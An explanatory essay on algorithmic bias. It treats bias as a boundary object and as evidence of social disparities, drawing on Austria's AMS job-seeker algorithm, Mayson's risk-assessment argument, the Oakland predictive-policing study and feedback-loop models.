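# Algorithmic bias as a boundary object, and as evidence of the disparities it reflects

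## What is algorithmic bias, and what is a boundary object?

Algorithmic bias occurs when an algorithm systematically treats social groups differently or works better for some than for others. A hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men is biased, and so is a face-recognition system that makes far more mistakes on Black women than on white men. Public attention to the problem has mostly followed scandals. The title of *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) is a slogan that students shouted while protesting against one such scandal. In 2020 the UK cancelled its university entry exams because of COVID-19 and used an algorithm to assign grades instead. The algorithm tended to lower state-school students' grades from those their teachers had given, while private-school students were more likely to have theirs raised.

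Most people who work on algorithmic bias treat it as a fault to condemn or repair. A few researchers have asked whether it could also be useful, first as something that people with opposed views of a system can argue over, and then as evidence about the society where the system operates. The first idea borrows the term "boundary object" from the sociology of science.

Some of the disagreement over bias comes from the word "algorithm". To a mathematician it may mean a bare set of logical steps, which it sounds silly to accuse of discrimination. Critics usually mean a whole computer system in use at a police force or a company. Stinson uses a definition in between, a set of rules for a particular task, and argues that bias depends on the task. Her example is alphabetical order, which school boards in the Toronto area used in 2020 to sort children into online classes. The boards could not hire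 teachers fast enough, and the classes at the end of the alphabet got theirs last. Children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, therefore started school two weeks late. Stinson also once supervised an exam in a hall where alphabetical sorting had placed about 80 students, nearly all of them Asian. That hall had the same desks and lighting as the others, so the sorting put nobody at a disadvantage.

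### Learning from past records

Most of the systems discussed here predict risk. One example is a tool that estimates whether a person leaving custody will get into trouble with the law again. Its developers use records of past cases, each containing inputs, such as age and number of earlier arrests, and an outcome, meaning what happened to that person afterwards. The outcome they want to predict is called the target variable. A training procedure adjusts a formula until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The formula then turns a new person's inputs into a score, and the agency that runs the tool picks a threshold above which a score counts as high risk. Any pattern that linked inputs to outcomes in the old records carries over to the new cases, whether or not it is justified.

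The target variable is often a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but nobody has a complete list of crimes and who committed them, so developers use arrests. A proxy can be less accurate for some groups than for others. If police patrol one neighbourhood much more heavily than another, and the same conduct therefore more often ends in an arrest there, a tool could predict arrests perfectly and still exaggerate the difference in crime between the two places. Checking the tool against more arrest records would not reveal the problem, because those records have the same defect.

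Stinson also uses the word "proxy" for inputs that carry information about a person's social group. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people, so even a surname's first letter carries some information about race. Leaving race out of the inputs therefore does not guarantee that the formula's results are unrelated to race. The Toronto data were accurate, so the bias there could not have been removed by correcting them. This counts against a popular view among AI researchers that systems are biased when their data are biased, and that better data are the cure. Stinson illustrates this view with remarks by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist.

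### Why the measure matters

Measured bias is algorithmic bias expressed as a number, such as a gap between two groups' error rates. The number depends heavily on which errors one counts. In a hypothetical example, the tool scores 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, and we later learn which of them the police arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
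| Re-arrested | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and re-arrested | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but not re-arrested | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that were right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of re-arrested people whom the tool missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of people not re-arrested whom the tool flagged | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

In both groups, four out of five people the tool flags are later re-arrested, and the tool misses the same share of the people who are re-arrested. By those two measures, it is unbiased. But among people who are not re-arrested, the tool wrongly flags 20% in group A and 5% in group B.

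This is arithmetic and has nothing to do with careless programming. Write *p* for the share of a group that the police re-arrest, *v* for the share of flags that are right, and *c* for the share of re-arrested people whom the tool catches. The false-alarm rate is then

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*.

Here *v* and *c* are both 0.8 in each group, so the second and third terms multiply to 0.2 for everyone. The first term is 50/50, or 1, in group A and 20/80, or 0.25, in group B, which gives false alarm rates of 20% and 5%. As long as *v* and *c* are equal across the groups and the tool makes some mistakes, any difference in *p* produces a difference in false alarm rates. Removing that difference would require *v* or *c* to differ between the groups. If the tool still caught the same 40 people in group A but its false alarm rate there fell to 5%, its flags would be right about 94% of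 the time in A and 80% of the time in B, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

So two people can look at the same table and disagree about whether the tool is biased without either being mistaken. An official who has to act on the flags will probably care most about how often they are right. A member of group A who has done nothing wrong has more reason to care about false alarms. The gap they are arguing over comes entirely from the first term, the 50 re-arrests against 20, which the tool's error rates don't explain. That difference might come from a disparity in the event, meaning that people in group A did commit more crimes, or from a distortion in the record, meaning that police more often arrested them for the same conduct. It could easily come from both.

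### Three sources of bias

The usual way of sorting biases by origin comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They used "bias" to mean unfair discrimination rather than in its neutral, statistical sense. By their definition, a system discriminates unfairly when it denies people an opportunity or a good, or assigns them something undesirable, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. They distinguished three kinds of bias.

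- **Preexisting bias** exists independently of the system and usually before it, either in society at large or in the people who design the software, who may or may not be aware of it. Arrest records that reflect uneven policing would bring it into a risk tool.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers translate a messy concept into something a computer can handle. Stinson calls the category a hodge-podge. It runs from screens too small to show every option to the misuse of random-number generators and to algorithms used in settings that do not suit them.
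- **Emergent bias** appears in use, typically some time after the design is finished, when new knowledge cannot get into the system or when its users turn out to differ from the ones its designers expected. Written instructions for people who cannot read are an example.

Some cases fit more than one category of bias. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a central system, which could then decide where to send road-repair crews. Richer neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they reported more bumps. Stinson points out that one could call this preexisting bias, because the inequality in phones was already there, technical bias, because the app needed features that only certain phones had, or emergent bias, because the designers had misjudged who would be using it. She suggests asking where in the system the bias occurs separately from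 who, if anyone, is to blame. People can collect a biased dataset without being irresponsible, and a programmer with good intentions can still produce an unfair model.

The category matters in practice because it hints at a remedy. Calling Street Bump's problem technical suggests a better app, while calling it preexisting draws attention to who can afford a phone. In *Bias as Boundary Object*, Grill, Fischer and Cech (2023) sorted the faults of an Austrian algorithm for classifying job seekers into these three kinds. They argued that biases, once spelled out, can let different parties debate and challenge a system without first reaching a consensus. Their argument relies on the concept of a boundary object, which comes from a study of a zoology museum.

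### What a boundary object is

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, wanted to explain how people with different aims manage to do scientific work together. They studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, between 1907 and 1939. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a shipping and sugar fortune, founded and funded the museum because she wanted a record of California's disappearing wildlife. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, was developing a theory of how environmental change drives natural selection, and he needed many specimens with exact notes on where and when each animal had lived. Amateur collectors liked expeditions and cared about conservation. Trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained that they could hardly be persuaded to kill an animal without breaking its skull. The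 university's administrators cared about the funds and prestige the museum brought in.

These people never agreed on what the museum was for. Star and Griesemer argue that they didn't have to, because they could all use the same things. A coyote skin was merchandise to a trapper, a piece of vanishing California to a collector and, if it was properly labelled, a data point to Grinnell. They used California itself in a similar way. The collectors' maps of the state showed campsites and trails, and the biologists' maps showed shaded ecological "life zones", but both had the same outline.

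Star and Griesemer call such things boundary objects. They are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". In common use they are loosely defined; each group gives them a tighter definition for its own work. They can be physical things or ideas. The museum supplied four types, which Star and Griesemer did not think exhausted the possibilities:

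- repositories, such as the specimen collection, from which each group can take what it needs without negotiating over purposes;
- ideal types, such as the concept of a species, which describe no single specimen exactly and are useful partly because they are vague;
- coincident boundaries, such as the outline of California, which different groups fill in differently;
- standardized forms, such as the one that collectors filled in when they obtained an animal.

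The arrangement took a lot of work to maintain. Grinnell drew up strict rules for how amateurs should label, preserve and take notes on animals, while he dealt with the question of why to record them. Star and Griesemer also list other ways to handle a clash of interests besides boundary objects: coercion, silencing and imposing one group's version on everyone else.

In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), Star, who co-invented the term, listed three components of the original idea. The first is interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups understand the object differently. The second is the structure of the groups' information needs and of the work they have to do. The third is the movement between a loose version of the object, which everyone shares, and the more exact versions that each group tailors to its own use. She complained that most people who borrowed the concept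 had concentrated on the first component, and had often confused it with the third. On her point about work, the online guide *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* explains that boundary objects arise when members of different communities have to collaborate on something, and so have a requirement in common even though their interests differ.

Her complaint is a fair test of whether bias is a boundary object. Bias has the flexibility, since the official and the member of group A already read the same table differently. The third component is also plausible, because people go back and forth between the loose charge that "the tool is biased" and an exact one, such as 20% false alarms against 5%. The shared work is harder to find. The museum's participants mostly wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and those who did not could be paid. The parties to a dispute over a risk tool may share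 only the need for someone to decide whether to keep it, though perhaps that is enough. If they don't share even that, calling bias a boundary object adds little to the observation that people disagree.

Star also expected administrators and regulators to interfere with the movement between loose and exact versions. In a passage Moore quotes, she wrote that they try "to standardize and make equivalent" the two. A rule that defined bias as one gap in error rates would do this. It would make tools easier to compare but would also rule out complaints that the chosen measure does not capture.

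### From critique to evidence

In *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) build on this account of bias. They describe a boundary object as something that offers a lens for critique and for confronting different parties' views, despite disagreement about its nature. This differs from the museum case, where the purpose was to get work done together, and leans towards the flexibility that Star thought her readers overused. However, Ziosi and Pruss want to use bias as "a pragmatic device to address the disparities it mirrors", rather than treat it only as "an object of and for critique".

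The last three words rest on what can be called the mirror argument, the claim that an algorithm's bias reflects inequality already present in society or its records. Ziosi and Pruss note that this claim is widespread, but that people less often take bias seriously as evidence that could help those at a disadvantage. They ask whether bias can be used this way and how, "if at all", it can serve affected communities, meaning the people put at a disadvantage by a system or by the disparity behind its bias. To explore this question, they interviewed 18 people, most of them from the Chicago area, about a crime-prediction algorithm.

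Their proposal changes how one responds to the gap between 20% and 5% in the invented tool above. A developer who regards the gap as a fault will try to shrink it by changing the threshold or the formula. Someone who uses it as evidence will want to know why the police re-arrested 50 people in one group and 20 in the other, and may ask for changes unrelated to software, such as different patrols or more help for people leaving custody. Choosing between those changes requires knowing how much of the difference comes from people's conduct and how much from the policing, which the table doesn't show.

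## How was bias used as a boundary object in the dispute over Austria's job-seeker algorithm?

Grill and colleagues developed the idea of bias as a boundary object from a dispute over unemployment policy. In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced a statistical model that would predict job seekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups. The model, officially named AMAS (from the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system"), became known as the AMS algorithm. The number of job seekers was rising while the budget stagnated, and the government and the Court of Auditors were pressing the AMS to become more efficient. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, including Grill and Fischer, reconstructed the planned rules from official documents in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020).

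| Group | Prediction | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least a 66% chance of 90 days' work within 7 months | Less, because these people should find work without it |
| B | Everyone else | The main focus of spending |
| C | At most a 25% chance of 180 days' work within 24 months | Less from the AMS, with supervision by an outside institution |

The AMS said it concentrated on group B because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the hiring chances of people in groups A and C. Its counsellors were still supposed to make the final decision about each person.

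### How the score worked

In a later judgment, the Austrian Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) listed the model's inputs as age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the state of the regional labour market and the length of the person's current case at the AMS. The model did not use motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

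The AMS hired a research company, Synthesis Forschung, to build the model, and *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documents the method. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a coefficient, a positive or negative number estimated from past cases. The program adds up a person's coefficients to get a total, *s*, and converts it into a predicted chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). In the company's published illustrative model, the coefficient for being female was −0.14. Being over 30 lowered the total, and being over 50 lowered it more. Disability, non-EU citizenship and care duties also lowered the total, but care duties counted only for women.

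A coefficient of −0.14 multiplies a person's odds of finding work (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 0.87. If the short-term model gives a man a 68% chance, his odds are about 2.13. A woman whose other entries are identical has odds of about 1.85, or a 65% chance. He goes into group A, and she goes into group B, where she would get more support. Near the lower threshold, the deduction has the opposite effect. If the long-term model had the same coefficient, a man with a 27% chance would stay in group B, while the matching woman, at 24%, would drop into group C. The model did deduct points for being a woman, but whether this put a particular woman at a disadvantage depended on her chance before the deduction.

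People with several deductions were the most likely to lose out. Someone who would otherwise have a 35% chance would need a total deduction of 0.48 to fall to 25%, more than three times the coefficient for gender. A woman over 50 with care duties and a non-EU passport could plausibly have deductions that large. Lopez (2021), in *Bias does not equal bias*, objects to the system mainly because it directed resources to people who were slightly disadvantaged and sent those with multiple disadvantages elsewhere. An evaluation of the outside support for group C had warned that it might be a "one-way street".

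### The AMS's defence

The AMS replied that its model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. On this view, the coefficients represented discrimination by employers, and taking that into account in a realistic prediction was not discriminatory. The head of the AMS similarly defended counting care duties only for women, saying that such duties had hardly any effect on men's job prospects in the data. The AMS was using the mirror argument to defend its own system.

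Allhutter and colleagues dispute that the model was a neutral picture of the market. For example, the law allowed the AMS to collect data on employers' recruiting and hiring behaviour, but the model used none of it. The model therefore presented a woman's lower chances as a fact about her, without reference to employers. Allhutter and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If people in group C get less help, fewer of them may find work, and when the AMS updates the model with these results, their group's predicted chances fall further. They acknowledge that practice would be less simple, since counsellors could overrule the classification and people under 25 would get full support in any group. The AMS could also point to a policy of equal funding for women and men, although that policy had recently ended.

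Lopez accepts more of the AMS's description. In Lopez's view, the negative coefficient for women is a correct, if simplified, reflection of how the Austrian labour market treats them, and removing it would make the predictions less accurate without changing the market. But Lopez concludes that an agency that knows which people face the most discrimination could support them first, whereas the AMS planned to give them less support.

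I think the AMS's defence is weakest in this step from predicting employment to allocating support. The coefficients estimate who gets hired, but don't estimate how much a training course would improve a particular person's chances, which is what the AMS needs to know to decide who should get one. The AMS also argued from experience that expensive programmes made little difference to people in group C, but the model's accuracy isn't evidence for that.

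### The biases that researchers named

Grill and colleagues used internal documents that the public could not see for their own analysis. The wider research project included more than 134 internal and public documents, according to Cech's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2022). Grill and colleagues sorted the problems into Friedman and Nissenbaum's three kinds of bias, according to whether the fault lay in the technical design, arose in use or already existed in society.

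They listed problems of measurement, rigidity and coarse variables under technical bias. Allhutter and colleagues give several examples that fit. The model coded every occupation as either "production" or "service", even though the AMS's own classification had nine groups and many jobs involve both. It treated women as one group, although some sectors prefer to hire them. A single percentage point could decide whether someone kept full support. The full system was also much harder to check than the published example suggests. It consisted of 96 models, one for each combination of two time horizons, four populations and 12 stages of a case. The company published precision figures of 80% to 91% for some models, but none for many others.

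Their emergent biases included disruptive events that change the labour market, such as COVID-19. The model had learned from cases going back to 2015, and the pandemic hit sectors such as tourism and retail very hard. Lopez discusses the same problem but calls it technical bias, on the grounds that using old data to predict a changed market is a conceptual error. Two careful analyses of one system therefore put the same defect in different categories. The choice matters because "emergent" suggests that the world changed after the designers had finished, while "technical" suggests that they should have known better.

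Preexisting bias covered variables that acted as proxies for inequality. Allhutter and colleagues warn, for example, that the regional labour market variable could stand in for a region's long-term poverty or for the ethnic minorities who live there. This variable compared the number of people registering as unemployed at a local office with the number leaving for jobs. The company also built separate models for people with incomplete employment records, including one for people with a "migration background". The head of the AMS said that the system did not consider ethnic descent and so did not break anti-discrimination law. Allhutter and colleagues thought it very likely that migration background and ethnic descent were correlated.

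### A shared complaint without a shared diagnosis

The inquiries into the AMS algorithm suggest how named biases might let critics challenge a system without a consensus, as Grill and colleagues argue. A Social Democratic member of parliament asked mainly about the organisational process around the system. The Ombudsman Board criticised the lack of explanation for the 7-month and 24-month periods, and the Ombud for Equal Treatment sent 20 questions about the data, the models and their consequences. The digital-rights group epicenter.works asked about technical details, audits and costs. They could all pursue their own concerns without settling whether the −0.14 was an error, illegal discrimination or an accurate statistic.

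After several inquiries, the company published a second document, on the model's social compatibility, in which it described the algorithm as a "second opinion" for counsellors. The AMS also told the Ombud for Equal Treatment that it had set the thresholds so that mistakes would tend to put people in group B, where they would not lose support. The company had given a different reason in its first document, that the thresholds maximised a measure of accuracy. Outsiders could compare the two explanations only because of the inquiries.

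Bias in this dispute only partly fits Star's full definition of a boundary object. People interpreted the gender coefficient differently. They also moved between a loose version of the complaint, that the algorithm discriminated, and exact versions suited to their own work, such as a coefficient for a statistician or a protected characteristic for an equality lawyer. Star also requires that the object arise from the needs of some shared work. The critics had such work, because they all needed to find out how the system operated before they could challenge it. The AMS answered their questions but was trying to get the system into use, which is hard to call collaboration. I therefore think bias plausibly served as a boundary object among the critics, but was closer to an ordinary subject of argument between them and the AMS. Even its role among the critics is uncertain, since several of the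 inquiries were as much about transparency and costs as about bias.

### Who carries the object between groups?

A regression coefficient means little to most job seekers without an explanation. Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, examined a similar difficulty in the United States, where the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. This technique adds random noise to published counts to make individuals harder to identify. A lower value of its parameter, epsilon, gives more privacy but less accurate counts.

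The Bureau made a serious effort to involve outsiders. It released its source code, explanatory videos and interactive notebooks, and held webinars and consultations. Between 2018 and 2021 it also published six sets of demonstration data, made by running the new system on the 2010 census, so demographers could test the effects on their own work. Abdu and colleagues describe these materials as boundary objects, and some of them worked. At one workshop, data users found that a late processing step was distorting the counts, and the Bureau concluded that it needed structural changes. The Bureau also cited data users' feedback when it settled on a much higher epsilon than it had first proposed.

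But other groups came to trust the census less. The National Congress of American Indians complained that the Bureau had pitched its consultations with tribes "at far too high literacy levels for a lay audience". People who encouraged participation in the census wondered why they should bother if the results would be so noisy. Abdu and colleagues conclude that boundary objects "cannot travel alone" and need trusted experts from the communities concerned to carry them between groups.

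This seems right but incomplete. The evidence is a single case, which Abdu and colleagues studied through public documents, without comparing it to a community that had such an expert. Some of the distrust was also about the substance of the Bureau's decisions. The Bureau had turned down a request from the National Congress of American Indians to leave state-level counts for tribal areas unaltered. A trusted expert could have explained that refusal more clearly, but the tribes would still have had noisier data.

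In Austria, researchers did some of the work of communicating the technical findings outside their field. Cech, Fischer and Lopez were among five people who wrote about the algorithm for the news site Futurezone in 2019, and Cech, Lopez and Grill contributed to a law journal article in 2020. This probably helped officials and journalists use the findings. It is less clear whether it helped the people the model would have put in group C much, and Abdu and colleagues' condition of a trusted expert from within the community would be hardest to meet for them.

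### The researchers' own warnings

Grill and colleagues compared four frameworks for classifying bias and are wary of them. They argue that each framework is political because it prioritises some aspects of a system and disregards others. The frameworks also differ in how finely they divide biases, which can affect what an analyst finds, and they tend to favour explanations centred on the algorithm over those centred on social structures.

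The census dispute similarly concentrated on epsilon, a single number that anyone could ask the Bureau to raise or lower, while choices such as which counts to leave unaltered were harder for outsiders to influence. The −0.14 attracted attention in the same way because it was easy to quote and sounded obviously unfair, but deleting it would have left the thresholds and the plan to spend less on group C in place.

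They also warn that the word "bias" implies an unbiased centre that has been distorted. For the AMS algorithm, it is hard to say what that centre would be. It could be a model that predicts equally well for everyone, one that ignores gender, or one that predicts what would happen in a labour market without discrimination. All three would still sort job seekers by their prospects, so listing the ways the algorithm departs from any of them would not capture an objection to the sorting itself.

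They also fear that a framework could stabilise a problematic notion of bias if it became a standard or entered the law. Lopez's own typology shows how the law can narrow the notion. It ties undesirable bias to anti-discrimination law, which makes the concept much more precise but, as Lopez admits, leaves out economic inequality because poverty is not a protected characteristic. A deduction for having little education also does not count as undesirable.

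Grill and colleagues recommend treating biases as starting points for reflection on harmful impacts, questioning the imagined unbiased centre, and looking for deeper explanations and histories that include power and the perspectives of marginalised people. For the AMS algorithm, that would mean moving from the gender coefficient to questions about employers and about why the budget required a group C at all. I find this persuasive as advice to researchers, but it has a drawback for the boundary-object strategy. An equality ombud can act on a gender coefficient but has no power over the national budget, so some of the allies may find a broader critique harder to use.

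### The court case

Data protection law eventually stopped the system. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the AMS from processing data for it from 1 January 2021, when counsellors were due to start using it, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The authority argued that the law governing the AMS set out its general tasks but did not authorise this kind of profiling. It also considered the scores automated decisions of a kind that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts. Counsellors formally made the final decision, but only internal guidelines required this, and the authority thought some might simply adopt the score.

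None of this depended on whether the model treated women or older people worse. The authority had opened the case on its own initiative during a public dispute in which the gender coefficient featured heavily, so complaints about bias may have helped prompt it. But by the time the system's defenders responded in the Austrian Parliament, the subject had shifted from bias to data protection, and one speaker accused the Freedom Party (FPÖ) of inventing a data-protection scandal.

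The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It held that existing law allowed the AMS to process the data and that the decisions were not fully automated, because counsellors made them. The court considered the risk that busy counsellors would routinely accept the score to be a matter of staff supervision, outside the scope of the case. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set that judgment aside in December 2023, and the lower court had to reconsider the case. On 1 September 2025 it ruled for the AMS again, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). It found that counsellors kept full authority to decide and could use other information to override the algorithm. The data protection authority could then challenge the ruling only through an extraordinary appeal.

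The tool no longer exists, although Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting its continued use. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the 2020 ban also covered storage, so the AMS deleted everything connected with the system that autumn, before it won its first case. AMS head Johannes Kopf put the loss at around €2.5 million. He said the AMS would not revive the project because too much time had passed, and that anyone building such a system today would probably use AI instead of regression.

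## Does a biased algorithm mirror society?

The AMS defended its model as a realistic picture of a harsh labour market. Sandra Mayson, an American law professor, makes much the same claim about tools that predict crime, but she means it as a warning about prediction in general.

### Mayson's argument

Mayson (2019) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that predicting a person's risk means looking at what happened to similar people before and assuming that it will keep happening unless somebody intervenes. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, traits that are more common among Black people will correlate with arrest in the records, and a method that predicts arrest accurately will predict it more often for Black people. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, and forcing the two groups' predictions to match only replaces one gap with another.

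None of these steps requires a computer. A judge deciding whom to release before trial also relies on past cases, but from memory rather than from a dataset. Mayson compares the algorithm to a precise mirror and the judge to a cloudy one, and concludes that going back to judges would hide the inequality without reducing it.

The step from algorithms to judges is weaker than the rest of the argument. Judges who predict from experience will also carry an unequal past forward, but not necessarily to the same degree. A judge might be more prejudiced than the records are, or might know something about local policing that isn't in them. Mayson's experience as a public defender in New Orleans illustrates the second possibility. Police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, so she could infer little from a Black man's three past arrests. Three arrests of a white man were a bad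 sign, because police hardly ever arrested white men. An algorithm that ignores race would give both men the same score. Mayson suggests letting the algorithm weigh arrests differently by race, which in such a city would lower Black defendants' scores on average and make the tool more accurate.

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Benjamin Eidelson (2021), another legal scholar, argues that if an algorithm were no more pessimistic about disadvantaged groups than about others, either the algorithm would be distorted or the groups would not really be disadvantaged. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that the gap in predictions comes partly from biased data and partly from unjust facts that the data describe accurately.

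### Distortion and disparity

Mayson thinks much of the debate about race and risk assessment goes wrong because people assume one of these sources without saying so. Risk tools predict arrests, but most crimes never lead to one. Among the US police agencies that reported to the FBI in 2017, arrests cleared 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences. The Black arrest rate that year was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high.

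A gap like this could arise because the records misrepresent how often each group offends. Cannabis is the usual example, since Black and white Americans use it at about the same rate but police have arrested Black users much more often. The groups could also differ in how often they offend, and such differences do not all run in one direction. Mayson cites studies in which white and Hispanic college students used illegal drugs at significantly higher rates than Black and Asian students, and notes that white men committed the vast majority of US mass shootings over three decades. Where poor Black communities do have higher rates of some crimes, she attributes this to segregation and a lack of resources and opportunity, and rejects the idea of an innate tendency. For violent crime, she reports other researchers' opinion that the gap in arrests reflects a gap in offending, but says she has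 neither the data nor the expertise to judge.

The two explanations call for different responses. If the record is distorted, developers should look for a better target variable, and if they cannot find one, Mayson thinks they should not predict that event at all. The same difficulty arises outside criminal justice, as when a hospital uses expected costs as a proxy for medical need. If the disparity is in the event itself, no change to the data or the formula will remove it, and Mayson would instead have courts respond to people at high risk with more support and less detention. Her scheme therefore depends on telling the two explanations apart, which she admits is sometimes impossible.

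### Two worlds with the same arrests

A small invented example shows why. North and South are two districts with 1,000 residents each, and nobody commits more than one offence.

| | Offences | Share of offences leading to arrest | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world, North | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| First world, South | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Second world, North | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Second world, South | 100 | 40% | 40 |

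In the first world, people in both districts behave the same way, but police catch offenders in the South twice as often. In the second, police are equally effective everywhere, but the South has twice as much crime. In both worlds, a model trained on the arrests will estimate a risk of 2% for a resident of the North and 4% for a resident of the South, and more arrest records would not help distinguish the two worlds.

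The ratio of arrests between the districts is the ratio of offences multiplied by the ratio of arrest rates. In the records, this product is 2, which could be 1 × 2, 2 × 1, or a mixture, such as if the North had 80 offences and an arrest rate of 25%. The North could even have 200 offences and an arrest rate of 10%, so the arrests do not establish which district has more crime, or by how much.

Telling these worlds apart requires a count of offences that does not come from the police. An anonymous survey of residents about their own conduct would find 100 offenders in each district in the first world, and 50 in the North and 100 in the South in the second. But people would have to be equally honest in both districts. If everyone in the South answered truthfully while half the offenders in the North did not admit it, the first world would look like the second. The city could instead raise the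 arrest rate in the North to 40%, which would double arrests there in the first world and leave them unchanged in the second. That would be more convincing than a survey, but the city would have to be willing to try it and to check that the arrest rate had actually changed.

### Drug crime in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) makes this kind of comparison with real data, using police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and estimates of how many drug users lived in each part of the city. The national victim survey offers little help with bias in a particular city's records, so Lum and Isaac made their estimates by combining a national survey of drug use with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. The police records were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside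 them. Estimated drug use was much more evenly spread.

Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police departments. Black people would have been about twice as likely as white people to live where the algorithm sent officers, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. Drug policing in Oakland looks much more like the first world in the example than the second.

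The size of the effect is uncertain. National survey rates may not fit Oakland, and some drug users lie in surveys, although they have less reason to lie to health officials than to hide from the police. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, Lum's own summary of the work, makes clear that the comparison also assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. If dealers and buyers from all over the city met on a few streets, some of the concentration would be real.

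The Markup (2021) also points out that the experiment did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police department. PredPol replied, in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection to treating the experiment as an audit of PredPol, but in making it the company also concedes that drug records can be distorted in the way Lum and Isaac describe.

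### When predictions shape the next records

A prediction can also change the data it later appears to reflect. If police go where an algorithm sends them, they will find crime there, and the new records will support the next prediction. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent officers. Over the simulated year, the gap between the algorithm's forecasts for those places and for the rest of the city kept growing. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how the feedback loop works but not how strong it is in practice.

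Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that the loop can start without any police prejudice. Their simplest model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for recorded crimes in A and black balls for those in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The officer discovers crime at its true rate in both areas. The only defect is that nobody records crime in the area the officer did not visit.

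Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. If the urn holds *a* balls for A and *b* balls for B, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

0.11*b* / (0.10*a* + 0.11*b*).

When *a* and *b* are equal, this comes to 52.4%, which is the correct share for B. But as B's share of the urn rises to 52.4%, the officer visits B more often, which raises the chance that the next ball is for B to 54.8%. The share doesn't settle below 100%, so in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two crime rates are equal, the urn settles at a random share that depends on the starting balls and on luck, so the share doesn't reveal that the areas have the same crime rate.

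This extreme result requires that all the data come from officers' own discoveries. Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If the system gives both sources equal weight and the reports are accurate, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive has the officer spending about 53.6% of visits in B, close to the correct share of 52.4%. Runaway feedback is therefore a much bigger worry for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglary, which victims have reason to report. Still, when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's more complicated algorithm, it seemed to remain vulnerable even with many reports from residents.

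Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair. If police spend 90% of their days in one area, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other. In their simulations, this brings the predictions back to roughly the true crime rates. However, the repair corrects only for the number of visits. If officers in the South arrest people more readily on each visit, the remaining records are still distorted, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail once discoveries stop tracking true crime rates.

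Other loops change what happens as well as what is recorded. Eidelson describes how employers who expect less of a group hire fewer of its members, who then have less reason to invest in skills, which seems to confirm the employers' expectations. The possible loop in the AMS's predictions was similar. In such cases, a later survey would find a real disparity, and the predictions would be accurate partly because people had acted on earlier ones.

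### When models exaggerate

An algorithm's outputs might also be more skewed than the data it learned from, which researchers call bias amplification. Most recent measurements concern gender and occupation in systems that generate text or pictures, and many use labour statistics as the baseline.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of the image model Stable Diffusion. On average, women's share of the images was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, depending on the version. According to the statistics, women hold 48% of scientific jobs, but they appeared in 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists. The third version was worse than the two before it, and the fourth was better.

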